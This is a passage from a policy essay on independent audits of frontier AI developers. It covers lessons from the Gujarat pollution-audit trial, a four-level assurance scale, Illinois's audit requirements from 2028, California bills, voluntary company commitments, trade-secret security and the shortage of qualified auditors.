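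The second auditor therefore needs to get evidence elsewhere, such as the cloud company's bill, or repeat part of the training. Rechecking the first auditor's files would still be worthwhile, since it could expose someone who claimed to have confirmed a bill with the cloud company but never contacted it.

The 20% rate also needs to be applied differently. If an auditor in Gujarat invented ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the engineers would repeat at least one. An AI auditor might carry out only one large audit a year, and if a regulator rechecked one audit in five, a dishonest auditor would have an 80% chance of escaping a recheck that year. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit. If an auditor faked five of an audit's 50 tests, repeating ten at random would have about a 69% chance of including at least one fake.

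Paying auditors for accuracy is harder because somebody has to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could try this by removing a 40,000 chip-hour job from the auditor's copy of a developer's logs. An auditor who compared the copy with the cloud bill would find the gap. The regulator would have to reveal the test before the auditor finished the report, or the developer might be blamed for a discrepancy it didn't cause.

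The researchers raised the money for the central pool in Gujarat, so the trial did not test a levy on factories. For AI, a regulator could charge each large developer a fixed amount and pay the auditors itself. Developers would still pay for the audits, but none could punish its auditor by withholding the next contract. The regulator would also need to restrict consulting work, which a developer could otherwise use to reward a lenient auditor.

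### Four levels of assurance

An independent auditor can still miss false records if they assume the company is honest. In 2026, a group of AI policy researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make such assumptions explicit.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One AI system over a few weeks, by querying several versions of it and reading a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
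| 2, moderate | One or more systems and company practices over several months, with samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | The samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Any system, process or decision over several years, with full access to models, logs and compute accounts | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
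| 4, very high | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, checks built into the chips and inspections at short notice | Well-resourced people may be trying to cheat, but not by a completely unknown method | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level would reliably catch the kind of fraud WorldCom's executives committed. A level 2 auditor could find a careless falsification in a sample of logs, but would probably miss an undisclosed training run. Someone who reads that a developer has "passed an independent audit" therefore needs to know the level of the audit.

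Level 3 is the lowest level designed to catch most deliberate concealment. At that level, the researchers would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They do not say who should pay, but the options they list include insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy.

The researchers considered level 4 infeasible when they published the scale. They thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but were very unsure. Some of what is missing is technical.

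- Auditors need a way to show that nothing important is missing from the records. Accounting for every chip-hour would help, but someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which uses almost no compute.
- Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a fact about its training, such as the total compute, without revealing the underlying data. They still take far too much computation to use on frontier models.
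- Secure hardware can let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the tests. Trials have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.
- The monitoring equipment itself has to withstand tampering, and independent teams would need to spend time trying to fool it.

Level 3 looks like a more realistic target for compute records. Much of what it requires, such as permanent access to job logs and freedom to interview any employee, depends more on the developer's permission than on new technology.

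### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the only state whose law clearly gives outside auditors a regular role at AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, so nobody has carried one out yet.

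| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat trial | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on the findings? | In practice, yes | Only on their accuracy | No |
| What access does the auditor get? | Three visits a year | Three visits a year | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit |
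| Does anyone repeat the work? | Not routinely | Yes, 20% of readings | Apparently not |

The Illinois law bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment conditional on the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But the developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. An auditor who expects this has a reason to be lenient, even if the current contract follows these rules.

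The auditor gets much better access than in most voluntary arrangements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The auditor and developer could still disagree about what is "reasonably necessary", particularly if the auditor wants raw job logs and the developer offers a summary.

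It is also unclear how much the auditor has to check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the law, describes an audit of compliance with the section on the developer's safety framework. If DLA Piper's narrower description is right, an auditor might not have to test whether incident reports were complete. Neither description clearly includes checking whether a compute total is accurate.

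The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI are widely accepted. A careful auditor could read that phrase as requiring direct confirmation from a cloud company, but a less careful one could rely on the developer's own documents. Illinois could reduce this problem before 2028 by publishing a list of minimum tests.

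The public will see only part of the auditor's report. The developer has to publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A redacted report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a short guide by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. Developers have an incentive to write a flattering summary, as Wirecard did with KPMG's report. The auditor should therefore have to confirm publicly that the summary is fair.

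### California's bills and the voluntary promises

The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt more with who may audit or certify AI than with who pays. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Legislators have since amended both bills, so any final rules may differ.

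Enrolment would help a regulator find and remove bad auditors, but Gujarat was already certifying its auditors when they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Approving several private certifiers could make matters worse if developers were free to pick the most lenient one. The state could avoid this by assigning each developer a certifier.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* accurately describes it as self-policing. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably change auditors or leave the accord without a legal penalty.

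Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations are a first step towards keeping that promise.

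Embedded evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. American regulators already keep inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks for this reason. An evaluator who sits near the engineers may hear that a run took longer than planned and wonder why the declared total does not show it. Permanent access also avoids the advance warning that comes with announced inspections. Carnival used such warnings to prepare its ships.

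People who work closely with a company may start to see things its way. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But the firms in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each factory, so the trial provides little evidence about an evaluator who works in the same building for two years. Moving evaluators between developers would help, provided developers trusted them not to pass secrets between companies.

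The companies that signed the accord or made these promises deserve some credit for accepting outsiders before the law required it. But a regulator should not treat the promises as a substitute for an audit law, because developers can still decide whom to admit and when to stop admitting them.

### Trade secrets and security

The audit requirement was still contentious among some industry groups when the bill passed, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Developers have serious reasons to worry about outside access. Stolen weights could give a competitor or a foreign government a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the thief could run it without the developer's safeguards.

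The most detailed response comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draw on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. They think the risks are poorly understood, so developers restrict access for fear of a leak, and evaluators then lack the information to do a useful assessment. Google supported the project, but the proposals would open developers to more outside scrutiny, so they do not look like an excuse for keeping evaluators out.

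Hurel and colleagues identify six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal workings, its training data or the computers it runs on. They suggest how severe each of seven security risks is for each type of access. The developer and evaluator can then choose protections for the access a particular job needs and agree who is responsible for each protection. The general principles, familiar from computer security, are to give people only the access they need, end it on a fixed date, and plan for the possibility that an intruder has already got in.

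Four of the risks are that someone steals the model, reconstructs its abilities, manipulates it or bypasses its safeguards. These risks matter little for an auditor of compute records, who does not need access to the model.

The other three, which matter for any auditor with an account, are accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. The Beijing engineer who used an old password to delete his company's data shows why an auditor's login should expire automatically.

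A developer will want to record everything an auditor looks at, in case of a leak. But if its managers can watch the auditor's searches, they will know which job the auditor is looking into and could alter its records first, as WorldCom's staff did before Andersen's audit. A third party could keep the record instead and release it only if there were evidence of a leak.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to limit what is published than to limit what the auditor can see. The experts who read the unredacted records can work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement, with heavy penalties for a breach. If the developer still refuses to show them something, the audit report should say so. The auditor should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do when a client prevents them from obtaining evidence.

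### Too few qualified auditors

The paper that introduced the assurance levels estimated in early 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. If every developer had asked for an audit at the highest levels, these organisations could not have met the demand.

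The shortage is a good reason to introduce demanding audits gradually, but it is less serious for the records discussed here. Checking a model for dangerous abilities requires rare expertise, whereas an accountant who is good with data and an engineer who understands training can confirm a cloud bill, compare it with job records and follow up the differences. Illinois allows this kind of team. Latham & Watkins report that an auditor there can show competence through experience of employing or contracting with frontier-safety experts. A large accounting firm could lead the work and hire a few specialists.

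Cost seems a weaker objection for the largest companies. The Illinois audit applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of their revenue. Staff time would add to the cost, and a start-up below the revenue limit could find even a level 1 audit expensive.

The small number of clients is a harder problem. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal amounts to keep each below 15%, and there may not be many more than seven large developers. Accounting firms could meet the limit easily because they have thousands of other clients, but specialist nonprofits would struggle.

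A central pool would largely remove this difficulty, because the specialists would depend on the regulator for their income instead of on the developers. The regulator might also prefer favorable reports, especially if it had promised voters that AI was under control. Random assignment and rechecks by a second team would make pressure from the regulator easier to resist, because it would have to persuade both teams to report a false result.
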